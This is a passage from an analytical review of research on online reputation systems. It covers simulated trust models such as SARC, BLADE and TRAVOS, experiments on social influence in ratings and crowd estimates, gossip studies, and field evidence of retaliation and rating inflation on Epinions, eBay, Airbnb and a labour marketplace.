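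One of the published formulas also looks wrong. To find the chance that A would give a certain rating, the program should multiply the probability of each possible attribute value, given B's rating, by the chance that A would give that value the rating in question, then add up the products. Fang and colleagues use a ratio instead. By Bayes' rule, the only thing about A's candidate rating that affects this ratio is how often A gives it, so the formula, taken literally, would turn every rating B posts into A's most common one. Judging by their results, their program probably did something more sensible.

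The simulation had 200 buyers and 50 sellers of computers, which differed in five attributes: price, processor speed, processor type, graphics card and hard-drive size. In each round, every buyer dealt with one seller. The error was the average difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a seller's computed reputation and the reputation that the buyer's own tastes would have produced.

With no liars and no changes in behaviour, SARC had the smallest error throughout. BLADE and TRAVOS did only slightly better than a plain average of everyone's ratings, and the gaps between the methods narrowed as buyers gained experience. Further runs varied one condition at a time:

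| Condition varied | Errors across all four methods | SARC | The other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers who lie | 0.07 to 0.13 | Smallest error throughout | BLADE falls behind TRAVOS once more than half lie, but still beats plain averaging |
| Chance that a seller's products change | 0.04 to 0.09 | Almost steady | All three get worse |
| Chance that a buyer's tastes change | 0.07 to 0.16 | Steady | BLADE ends up about level with plain averaging, and TRAVOS does worse |

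TRAVOS and BLADE do worse when a seller's quality changes because they compare a buyer's past dealings with a recommender's. If two people with identical tastes deal with the same seller, one before its quality drops and the other after, they will seem to disagree. TRAVOS may then treat the recommender as a liar, and BLADE may infer a difference in taste that doesn't exist. SARC learns each person's standards from that person's own purchases, and its programs can update those standards from recent purchases.

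Adjusting for taste gives a real but modest advantage. In the runs with liars, the largest possible gap between the best and worst method was 0.06, or about a quarter of a star on a five-star scale. Even plain averaging still worked when everyone lied, but this result is suspect. The liars reversed their ratings, turning 0.9 into 0.1, but a rating that averages five attributes usually falls near the middle of the scale, where reversing it changes little, such as from 0.55 to 0.45. The researchers' explanation is that differences in taste partly masked the lies.

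Fang and colleagues also chose conditions that suited their method, SARC. The simulated buyers judged each attribute separately and then took a weighted average, which is nearly the same process that SARC assumes. All five attributes were facts that a reviewer could state. SARC did slightly worse than BLADE when none of the attributes was objective, and better once more than a fifth of them were. BLADE performed worst when buyers and recommenders had few dealings in common, though they reasonably observe that this is the usual situation in a real marketplace.

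SARC's accuracy improved quickly over the first five detailed reviews and slowly after that, so Fang and colleagues suggest a minimum of six. That isn't many for a regular customer, but many people never write any. They left tests on real data, such as eBay's, for future work.

### Separating taste from dishonesty

BLADE and SARC both treat a liar as someone with unusual tastes. This works if the liar lies the same way every time. But a reviewer could submit six honest reviews and then start selling five-star ratings, and SARC would convert those ratings as if they were sincere.

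Fang, Zhang and Magnenat Thalmann (2014), in *Subjectivity Grouping*, argue that BLADE and several later methods can mistake differences in taste for dishonesty, or the reverse. Their alternative assumes that an honest person with different tastes will disagree with the buyer consistently, while a liar's disagreements will vary as his interests change. The buyer's program sorts recommenders into taste groups by their rating habits and treats outliers as dishonest. It converts ratings from one group's standards to another's. It also uses ratings from liars who follow a fixed pattern, but ignores other liars. Because it pools the histories of similar people, it needs less data about each person.

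The researchers report better use of recommendations in a simulated marketplace and on data from Epinions and the film-rating sites Flixster and FilmTrust. But consistency is an imperfect test, because someone who is strict about hotels and easy-going about films also looks erratic. The researchers acknowledge that honest people's standards may vary between categories.

### Finding recommenders with the same taste

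A buyer doesn't need to convert ratings if she can find people who share her taste. In Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer's *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network*, agents do this without comparing their tastes directly. Each agent knows about one category of products, such as books on medieval archery. To choose from another category, it asks its neighbours in the network, who recommend something they like or pass the question on. The agent multiplies the trust values along the path to each recommender and is more likely to follow recommendations that arrive by high-trust paths. It then tries the product and adjusts its trust in the neighbour who supplied or forwarded the advice.

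Trust starts at 0.5 and, with suitable settings, falls faster than it rises. In one such setting, two good recommendations raise it to 0.60 and then 0.68, a bad one drops it to 0.14, and it takes three more good ones to bring it back above 0.5. Trust ends up near 1 between neighbours with identical tastes and near 0 between those with opposite tastes. Walter and colleagues calculate that between these extremes trust will match the similarity of tastes, but their approximation ignores the faster fall. For a neighbour whose recommendations are good nine times out of ten, it predicts trust of 0.90, while applying the updates one by one gives an average of about 0.69. People whose tastes are close but not identical therefore trust each other less than their similarity warrants.

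One simulation had 100 agents and scored each choice as 1 if the agent liked the product and −1 if it didn't. When the population was split equally between two opposite tastes, agents who picked a recommendation at random averaged 0. Agents who used trust came close to 1 after a while, even when the nearest like-minded expert was several steps away.

When groups are unequal in size, the minority has the most to gain from trust. Suppose 90% of agents have one taste and 10% the opposite. If agents choose at random, the majority averages 0.8 and the minority −0.8. The overall average is 0.64, which looks respectable only because the minority is small. When agents used trust, the overall average stayed near the maximum as the minority shrank, until the minority made up only a tenth of the population. By then, its members had lost touch with one another and began to choose badly.

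The density of the network matters because like-minded agents need a path that runs through other like-minded agents. A single link of low trust makes the product of the trust values along the path low. In a random network, a group that makes up half the population begins to join into one large cluster when agents average about two contacts each, while a group that makes up a tenth needs about ten. Walter and colleagues give a stricter requirement because they compare a group's internal links with the size of the whole population. Once the groups are well connected, adding links brings little further benefit.

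Those paths matter more when knowledge is sparse. With 50 categories and two tastes, each category had only one expert of each taste, so an agent had to reach one particular person. Performance suffered if agents handled each question only once, because good advice could arrive by a low-trust path even when a better path existed. Searching every path restored near-perfect choices but required much more computation. Trust helps most when tastes are moderately diverse. It adds nothing if everyone agrees, and performance at a given density fell as the number of tastes rose from two to four and then six.

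The method divides reputation by group almost by definition. Once trust between opposite types has fallen to zero, a book has one reputation among people who like it and another among people who don't. This is the right outcome for matters of taste, and the minority gains most from it.

The network can also split. In an extension with 40 agents, agents occasionally dropped contacts, and were more likely to drop those they trusted less. Agents who chose recommendations at random ended up in two disconnected clusters, because they kept testing all their contacts and found out which ones to drop. Agents who favoured trusted advice rarely tested their other contacts, so some links between the clusters survived. These results are snapshots of one small network, not measured averages.

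A split would do harm if one cluster discovered something that everyone needed to know, such as that a seller was a fraud. The model can't measure this harm because its agents are all honest and pass on only positive ratings, and it contains no product that both groups would reject. It therefore doesn't resolve Massa and Avesani's concern about echo chambers.

### Judging strangers by visible features

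All these methods need past ratings, and a newcomer has none. *Stereotypical trust and bias in dynamic multi-agent systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2013) lets agents use stereotypes instead. An agent learns which visible features went with good or bad conduct in its past partners, then uses those patterns to make a first estimate of a stranger's trustworthiness. Agents can also share their stereotypes, which gives a stranger a "stereotypical reputation" before anyone has dealt with it.

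The agents can store what they have learned as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a trust estimate. That estimate replaces the base rate in Jøsang's subjective logic. In a 2011 AAMAS workshop paper, Burnett and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, stereotypes raised agents' average gains in populations where partners came and went quickly.

The same paper suggests using relationships as features. Agents might learn that one instructor's students are reliable, even if no single student has a long record. The type of relationship matters, since a friend of many convicted criminals may deserve suspicion but their counsellor doesn't. Judging people by their associates can still mislead, as when a good worker has had a bad teacher.

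A stereotype should lose its influence as evidence builds up. Suppose a buyer has made three purchases from sellers in one town, all bad. The beta formula gives such sellers a score of 0.20, and she uses that as the base rate for the next seller from the town. If he serves her well twice, his score is 0.60, compared with 0.75 if she had started from 0.50. After 16 good purchases and four bad ones, the two scores would be 0.75 and 0.77, so the stereotype would hardly matter.

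But those purchases may never happen, because given a choice between a stranger at 0.20 and one at 0.50, she will pick the second, and her view of the town won't change. If she passes the stereotype on to nine other buyers who have never dealt with anyone from the town, they will avoid its sellers too, and ten people will hold an opinion based on three purchases. Unlike a false report about one seller, a false stereotype harms everyone who has the feature (on real platforms, this may be race), including sellers who haven't yet joined the market.

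Burnett and colleagues describe a version of this trap in which no individual judgment is mistaken. If agents learn that experienced workers do better, they stop hiring inexperienced ones, who then can't gain experience. This suits employers at first, but it concentrates work among experienced workers. Stereotypes can also last without prejudice. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) simulated learning agents and found that the need to coordinate with others was enough to carry stereotyped expectations and behaviour from one generation to the next. They note that people usually blame stereotypes on biased motives or limited ability to process information instead.

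Stereotypes can also help expose bias. Burnett and colleagues suggest learning from the features of both parties to a transaction, since agents of one type may treat agents of another type unusually well or badly. Applying this to recommenders could reveal that buyers from one town regularly underrate sellers from another, and those buyers' ratings could then be discounted or converted. However, someone has to buy from the underrated sellers to find out that the ratings are too low. A buyer who tries one takes the risk of a bad purchase alone, while every other buyer can use what she learns.

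## Controlled experiments on people who see others' opinions

Agents in a model copy or average others' opinions because the modeller programmed them to. To find out what people do, researchers randomly assign the opinions each person sees, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from those opinions.

### One false vote on a news site

For *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a working news site where users vote one another's comments up or down. According to MIT News, it lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers randomly gave some comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone.

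The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first viewer of an untouched comment, and no more likely to vote it down. The effect accumulated, and the comments given a false up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average. The typical score on the site was only 1.9, so the average gain was about half a point. But these comments were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, which few comments did.

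The comments drew 308,515 later ratings, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*. That is about three per comment, so one false vote was a large part of what a reader could see. A false vote would matter much less to a seller with thousands of ratings than to a new one.

A false down-vote on a comment made later viewers more likely to vote it down, but it increased their likelihood of voting it up even more. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, explains that the two reactions cancelled out, so these comments finished with about the same scores as untouched ones.

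According to Aral, the difference arises because people are more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones. Social ties on the site also played a part. Users could mark others as liked or disliked, and a news report carried by Observatório da Imprensa says that a commenter's friends tended to correct a false down-vote, while enemies didn't undo a false up-vote.

The general habit of voting up probably also helped false praise last and false criticism fade. False up-votes and false down-votes both led more people to vote. If 80% of votes on a site are up-votes, each extra vote adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. This gain adds to the effect of copying after a false up-vote but works against it after a false down-vote. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who commented on the study for MIT News, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site. On a site where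 people mostly post complaints, false criticism might last and false praise might not.

Extra turnout can't fully explain the inflated scores. Taylor and his colleagues followed the same users over time and found little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter. However, the proportion of up-votes changed within groups of similar users. They conclude that some people changed their opinions. Others may have changed only their votes, because agreeing is easier, but this inflates the score just as much.

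In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral describes how he meant to give a restaurant three stars on Yelp but gave it four after seeing a stranger's glowing five-star review next to the rating button. If the stranger's review had been fake and Yelp had later deleted it, Aral's extra star would have remained. A filter for dishonest recommenders wouldn't have removed it either, because Aral is an honest one.

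Copying also depended on the subject. False up-votes raised scores for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson asked whether the subjectivity of a topic might explain the difference. The experiment can't be used to tell, because the researchers didn't assign comments to topics at random.

### When ranking hides the target

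Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested false votes on Reddit and got a different result for false down-votes. Their programs picked new posts and comments, gave each an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, and recorded the score four days later. The researchers subtracted the false vote before comparing the groups.

| | Number studied | Effect of a false up-vote on the average score | Effect of a false down-vote on the average score |
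|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11% | −5% |
| Comments | 96,486 | No significant change | −37% |

The averages mostly reflect a few very popular items, since half of the posts ended with a score of 2 or less and most comments never received a vote. The null result for up-voted comments is also uncertain, because tests comparing the whole distribution of scores did find a difference.

Glenski and Weninger attribute much of the effect to visibility. On the site that Muchnik and his colleagues studied, newer comments appeared first, whatever their score. Reddit ranks items by votes and by default shows only the top 200 comments under a post. In a long discussion, one early down-vote may push a comment out of sight, so people who would have corrected the vote never see it. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't record where each comment appeared. Reddit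 also lacks the friendships that led users of the other site to correct false down-votes, so ranking may not be the only cause.

Sellers face the same problem when a marketplace ranks them by reputation. An undeserved bad rating drives away the customers who could have contradicted it for a new seller, much as a false stereotype lasts when nobody deals with the people it describes.

Hiding early scores is one remedy. In 2013 Reddit let moderators hide the votes on a comment for a set time after it was posted. Asking users to resist influence would probably do less, because they may not notice it. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users believed that social influence had little effect on their votes.

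People may also copy others' opinions less when they have other information. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports randomised experiments on a video-on-demand service, where customers were less swayed by earlier ratings than participants in previous studies were. It tentatively suggests that this is because customers could learn about a film's quality elsewhere. If so, earlier ratings should have the most influence when few people can check the target's quality, which is also when buyers most need recommendations.

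### Eight histories of the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories at once to test how far a whole ranking depends on early luck. Adding a false vote to a site can show that a small influence changes a score, but it can't show how much the ranking depends on luck, because each site has only one history.

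One experiment offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided into eight "worlds", all starting with zero downloads, and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose independently. They measured luck by the song's unpredictability, which was the average difference between its shares in each pair of worlds. If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 8% in a third, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 points, and its unpredictability would be 4 points.

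Seeing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable. Popular songs gained a larger share than they did among independent listeners, and which songs became popular varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Early luck had a similar effect in one of the EigenTrust simulations.

Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The list made the counts more prominent, but it also put popular songs where people would see them first, so the comparison can't separate trust in other people's choices from the effect of position. Glenski and Weninger describe work by Lerman and Hogg, who found that ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results, while random order gave the least biased ratings but showed users a lot of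 dull material.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a music market used by 12,207 people. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered.

Van de Rijt, in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that whether an early error lasts depends on whether social influence exceeds a critical strength. A simple case shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose that 70% of people who judge for themselves prefer the better of two songs, but the worse one has an early lead. If a share f of newcomers simply pick the leader, the better song gets

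0.7 × (1 − f)

of the new downloads. It catches up only if this is more than half, which requires f to be below about 29%. If 90% preferred the better song, it would catch up as long as f stayed below about 44%. Large differences in quality can therefore survive a level of copying that makes the order of similar songs a matter of luck.

The music experiments studied people's choices rather than their reports about trust. The "best" song is only the one most popular with that audience. Participants could listen to a song for free before choosing it, whereas a buyer usually has to pay to test a seller. Salganik and colleagues suspect that social influence is stronger in real markets, where marketing and critics add to it and people can discuss their opinions.

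### Does seeing other people's estimates make a group less accurate?

Songs have no correct rating, so other researchers use questions with a factual answer. Participants answer alone, see others' answers, and may then revise their own.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested 144 students in groups of twelve. Participants saw no one else's answers, the group's average, or everyone's answers. Seeing others' answers reduced the diversity of opinions without making the group's answer more accurate, but participants became more confident.

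Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They placed 1,360 people in groups of forty. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate after people exchanged estimates. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to all the others, the average improved if that person's estimate pulled it towards the truth and got worse if it pulled the other way.

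The shape of the network can't explain the conflict by itself, because nobody held a privileged position in Lorenz's groups either. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as accuracy. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the estimates

Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people estimate 70, 110 and 150, for a mean of 110. After talking, they estimate 100, 110 and 120. The mean is still 110, so the group is no more accurate, but its members' average squared error has fallen from 1,167 to 167. This error always falls when estimates become less diverse and their mean stays the same. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) reports that individuals also became more accurate in groups of six who estimated proportions. The median individual error fell from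 11.9 to 10.0 after one exchange and to 9.8 after a second, on a scale of 0 to 100.

An outsider who consults the group may still be worse off. The truth is well inside the first range, 70 to 150, but at the edge of the second, 100 to 120. Lorenz and colleagues found the same kind of shift in their data. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the second set of answers more, although its mean is no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) similarly notes that biased crowds can move closer together around a wrong answer.

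Whether the mean becomes more accurate depends on who revises their estimates most. Becker and colleagues found that more accurate participants tended to revise less, and in DeGroot's model agents who hold on to their opinions have more influence. Suppose one person correctly says 100 and keeps 80% of the weight on her own view, while another says 140 and keeps 50%. Repeated averaging brings them to about 111, whereas the plain average is 120. If their weights were swapped, they would end up at about 129. A reputation system cannot safely rely on accurate people revising less, since people who hold firm about a seller may be prejudiced or paid.

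*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) offers another way to reconcile the results. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Equal influence gave smaller errors when first answers were roughly normally distributed, but unequal influence did better when a few answers were far too high.

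Such extreme answers are common when people guess quantities. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd et al., 2013) found that first answers to most of its 32 factual questions were consistent with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values.

Unequal influence can bring a group's estimate closer to the truth. Suppose nine people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Eight say 100 and one says 1,000, so the mean is 200. Now suppose one person, chosen at random, gets a third of the weight, and the mean gets the other two thirds. Eight times out of nine, that person said 100, and the result falls to 167. Otherwise, it rises to 467.

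Unequal influence therefore usually brings the group closer to the truth in this example. But the rare failure is so large that the average squared error rises from 10,000 to about 18,900. In their theoretical comparison, Almaatouq and colleagues use the probability of being closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that other measures of error can give different answers. In this example, the median would be exactly 100 even without an influential person.

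Their reanalysis also assumes that discussion can only make influence less equal than it was in the first, independent answers. It covers only positive quantities with a true value. Star ratings have a fixed maximum, which prevents one person from reporting a value ten times too high. So the case for unequal influence is probably weaker for reputations than for guesses about quantities. None of these experiments deals with subjectivity.

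Experiments have also tested clustered networks, in which a person's contacts know one another. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025) describes a study in which Centola found that a health behaviour spread better through clustered networks than through random ones, because people heard about it from several contacts. In a later experiment, Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people agree on names for images, and a committed minority of about 20% could overturn an established name. The result suggests that a coordinated minority could also change a shared verdict about a seller, but it gives little evidence about whether the new verdict would be accurate, because a seller's honesty, unlike the right name for an image, doesn't depend on agreement.

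### Gossip set against first-hand knowledge

Gossip experiments come closer to measuring trust, because participants judge people and can lose money by misjudging them. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) had 14 groups of nine students decide whether to help one another and write comments about others' conduct. More cooperative people received more positive comments, and participants helped more after reading positive gossip than after reading negative gossip.

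Gossip influenced decisions even when participants could see the target's actual record. The comments were about the same conduct as the record, so they added little or nothing to what a careful reader already knew about the target's actions. Letting them influence the decision is a one-step version of double counting. But participants may have had a sensible reason to use the comments, which also showed how someone else judged the conduct. In models of indirect reciprocity, people need to know this to predict how others will judge their own actions.

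In *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness* (2008), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski gave 11 groups of 12 students several comments about the same person. More gossip helped participants cooperate with people who cooperated themselves, and the researchers argue that false gossip has little effect when it is in the minority. That protection would disappear if most of the comments came from one mistaken observer and participants counted each comment as separate evidence.

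Takács and colleagues cite evidence from Hess and Hagen that listeners believe gossip more when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider how the gossiper is related to the target.

### Rivals, second opinions and returned gossip

*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (Samu and Takács, 2021) reports an experiment that tested whether 234 students in Budapest would still gossip honestly when they could gain by lying. In each round, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with two others. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1,500 forints and mutual defection paid each 500. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 2,000 and the cooperator got nothing.

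After five rounds, the researchers introduced gossip. Participants could send a happy, neutral or sad face about a randomly chosen person. Each participant also kept private scores, from 0 to 100, for how much they trusted the others.

The researchers created competition by tying each participant's pay to how their average score compared with those of five rivals. Each point above or below the rivals' level changed the participant's pay by 20 forints under high competition and 2 under low competition. Sessions also differed in how people could use a second message. In the control sessions, the second message could be about a new target. In the cross-checking sessions, a participant could ask someone else about the same target. In what the researchers called the social bonding sessions, the person who had received gossip could send some back.

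Participants' private scores responded to gossip almost as strongly as to experience when the news was good, and less strongly when it was bad:

| What a participant learned | Change in the private score |
|---|---|
| The partner cooperated | +8.6 |
| The partner defected | −9.1 |
| A happy face about the target | +7.4 |
| A sad face about the target | −5.1 |

The figures for messages are relative to a neutral face. They partly answer how people weigh gossip against their own dealings, which Giardini and colleagues list as an open question. But senders chose the happy and sad faces, so these weren't randomly assigned, and the estimates rely on statistical adjustment for what the receiver had experienced.

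Sad faces had no clear effect when the sender had a bad reputation, and their effect grew as the sender's reputation improved. Participants apparently used a single judgement of a person to decide both how to deal with them and whether to believe them, as EigenTrust does. This was reasonable here, but it would also make people more likely to believe slander from someone well liked.

Rivalry made gossip less honest. It cut the odds of a more positive message by about a quarter, regardless of how the target had behaved. The target's behavior still mattered much more, since those odds nearly quadrupled if the target had just cooperated with the sender. Participants also scored rivals about two points lower in private, although rivals' scores of one another didn't affect anyone's pay. The bias therefore spread from what people said to what they recorded for their own use.

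Stronger competition affected how people reacted to gossip more clearly than it affected what they said. Under high competition, sad faces hurt the person rated by about 2.5 points more and happy faces helped by about 2.5 points less, but dishonest gossip about rivals did not increase significantly. People also cooperated more, in 44% of decisions compared with 32% under low competition. Competition for reputation can therefore bias reports about people's behaviour while also improving that behaviour.

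Cross-checking removed the bias against rivals under low competition but not under high competition. Cooperation averaged 31% with cross-checking, compared with 40% with returned gossip and 42% in the control sessions. Participants who could cross-check often received conflicting messages, and senders became more cautious about praising people with good reputations. Each second opinion also replaced a message about someone new, so participants heard about fewer people. Each combination of competition and messaging had only two sessions, so one unusual group could have shifted the results.

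In the sessions with returned gossip, happy faces raised scores by 4.7 points more than they did in the control sessions, but this didn't lead to more cooperation. In all conditions, people who had cooperated more in the past still received more cooperation, so the reputations remained useful despite the bias.

Samu and Takács's results also allow a rough estimate of how much gossip affects what the listener then tells others. Participants sometimes gossiped about people they hadn't just played with, and each extra point in their private score for the target was associated with about 3% higher odds of a more positive message. A happy face that added 7.4 points to a listener's score would then raise the odds of the listener's own message being more positive by about 25%. After direct cooperation, those odds nearly quadrupled. This suggests that a single biased report loses influence quickly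 when listeners combine it with their own experience, as anchored agents do in Banerjee and Compte's model. The estimate assumes that private scores affect messages, which the experiment didn't test. It also covers only a single message, whereas a rumour may reach the same listener through several people.

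## Records from rating sites and everyday gossip

Samu and Takács had to create rivalry among their students by tying pay to scores. On real rating sites, people already have reasons to skew their ratings. Some of these sites have recorded both who trusts whom and who bought what.

### Predicting trust on Epinions

The review site Epinions used its members' marks of trust and distrust to decide which reviews each member saw. It paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, which encouraged many to game the system. Partly in response, the site added the distrust mark about six months after its launch.

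Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, studied a network of 131,829 members and 841,372 marks, 85% of which expressed trust. They hid one mark at a time and tried to predict it from the rest, using four kinds of inference. To guess whether Ana trusts Carla, a program can look for any of these patterns:

| Method | Pattern that suggests Ana trusts Carla |
|---|---|
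| Direct propagation | Ana trusts Ben, and Ben trusts Carla |
| Co-citation | Ana and Ben both trust Dev, and Ben also trusts Carla |
| Transpose trust | Carla trusts Ana |
| Trust coupling | Ana trusts Ben, and Ben and Carla both trust Dev |

EigenTrust and the discounting rules in subjective logic use only direct propagation. Co-citation did just as well in tests by Guha and colleagues, who had expected direct propagation to do best. With the best settings, co-citation's predictions were wrong 6.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for direct propagation. Combining all four methods, with most of the weight on these two, reduced the error to 6.4%.

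A program that always predicted trust would be wrong only about 15% of the time, so the researchers also tested on a balanced set of 498 trust marks and 498 distrust marks. The best method was wrong 14.7% of the time on this set, compared with 50% for guessing. Its error rates on the two sets imply that it misjudged about 3% of the trust marks and 27% of the distrust marks. It was therefore much weaker at predicting distrust, which matters most to a buyer trying to avoid fraud.

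How the final numerical score was turned into a yes or no mattered more than the choice between direct propagation and co-citation. The best method was to take the people Ana had already marked whose scores were closest to Carla's and use the majority label among them. Applying one site-wide proportion of trust to everybody instead raised the error on the balanced set from 14.7% to 25.3%.

The results provide little evidence about long chains of referral, because most of the pairs in the test were only two steps apart. They also measure how well a program predicts members' judgments of other people, not whether those judgments were deserved, so a program that perfectly reproduced the members' prejudices would have had no errors.

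### Why distrust isn't negative trust

When Ana distrusts Ben and Ben distrusts Carla, whether Ana should trust Carla depends on the reasons for the distrust. If Ana and Ben want opposite things, it makes sense for Ana to trust Carla. But if Ana distrusts Ben because he is a poor judge, and Ben thinks even less of Carla's judgement, Ana should distrust Carla strongly. Counting trust as +1 and distrust as −1 and multiplying along the path gives +1, or trust, in both cases, and the marks don't show which case applies.

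Loops cause stranger results. If Ana trusts Ben, Ben trusts Carla and Carla distrusts Ana, the product around the loop is −1, and Ana ends up distrusting herself. Repeated multiplication can also overwhelm opinions Ana has stated outright. Adding a constant to remove the negative numbers doesn't help, because zero would no longer mean "no opinion".

Guha and colleagues got their best results by letting distrust travel one step. Ana takes account of whom her trusted contacts distrust, but ignores the judgements of anyone she distrusts herself. With the other settings unchanged, the three treatments compare as follows:

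| Treatment of distrust | Error on all marks | Error on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Pass it on one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Treat it as negative trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

Negative trust did somewhat better than one-step distrust in a few other configurations. In the worst configurations, negative trust was wrong about 37% of the time, more than twice as often as a program that always predicted trust.

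### Retaliation on eBay

Every way of passing on opinions depends on what the first person was willing to report. Until 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other publicly, and each rating appeared immediately, so whoever rated second could respond to the first rating. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. Roughly 70% of traders left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have left feedback in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%.

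Buyers' and sellers' ratings also tended to agree, which could mean that a bad transaction annoys both sides. But the correlation was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Retaliation may not explain all of that gap, since a seller who rates first may do so when the payment arrives, before anything can go wrong with the delivery. The timing is stronger evidence of retaliation. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically took less than a day if the buyer had just given them one, and about three days if the buyer had been positive.

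Fear of retaliation keeps users from posting complaints. Two-thirds of the 742,829 users in one dataset from Bolton and colleagues had a perfect score. Yet they cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. In a sample from eBay's US site, buyers left neutral, negative or later withdrawn feedback in about 1% of transactions. If both figures applied to the same transactions, only about one dissatisfied buyer in twenty would have complained. Filters can't correct this bias because they only work on reports that users have filed.

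In 2007 eBay added detailed ratings that only buyers could give, and showed sellers just the averages. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating hid their dissatisfaction by leaving a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against 0.4% of these buyers, but against 47% of those who gave the lowest detailed rating and a negative public one.

Reciprocity also helps, because satisfied traders are more likely to leave a rating when they hope for a good one in return. When RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, began hiding ratings until both sides had rated or two weeks had passed, the correlation between the two sides' ratings dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. But programmers received fewer ratings, and their average rating hardly changed. In a laboratory market that Bolton and colleagues ran alongside the field study, a feedback score of 10 meant about a 50% chance of high quality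 under the open system, compared with about 80% when ratings were blind or when buyers could add one-sided ones.

### Simultaneous reviews on Airbnb

RentACoder changed its rules for everyone at once, so other events at the time could have affected the results. Airbnb ran a randomised test, which Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) analysed in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. In the control group, each review appeared as soon as its author submitted it. In the treatment group, neither side could read the other's review until both had written one or the time limit had passed. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, the limit was two weeks after checkout.

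Retaliation fell after the change. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, while reviews containing negative text became 12% more common among guests and 17% more common among hosts. People also wrote more reviews, apparently to see what the other side had written. However, guests' average rating fell by only 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star for a host averaging 4.7. Fradkin and colleagues found that the change didn't reduce adverse selection, the problem of poor hosts and guests doing business because others can't identify them.

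Missing reviews biased Airbnb's ratings more than retaliation did. About 69% of guests review their hosts. When Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who hadn't yet left a review, review rates rose by 70% and the share of five-star reviews fell by eight percentage points, so the guests who had stayed silent were less satisfied on average.

Even so, Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that guests and hosts were matched less well when reviews were paid for, probably because the paid reviews were less closely related to quality than the voluntary ones. A lower average rating is therefore not necessarily more informative, even if it looks more honest.

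### When nearly everyone gets five stars

Ratings can keep rising even when nobody can retaliate. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market that already revealed both sides' ratings at the same time. The average rating that employers gave workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers found data.

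Better work could explain such a rise in ratings, so the researchers looked for signs of satisfaction that employers were under less pressure to inflate, such as written comments. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, and used it to estimate that falling standards caused more than half of the increase over six years.

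The site also collected a private rating that it had promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who would definitely not rehire, 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Over the months when the site collected both ratings for the same jobs, the average private rating fell and the average public rating rose.

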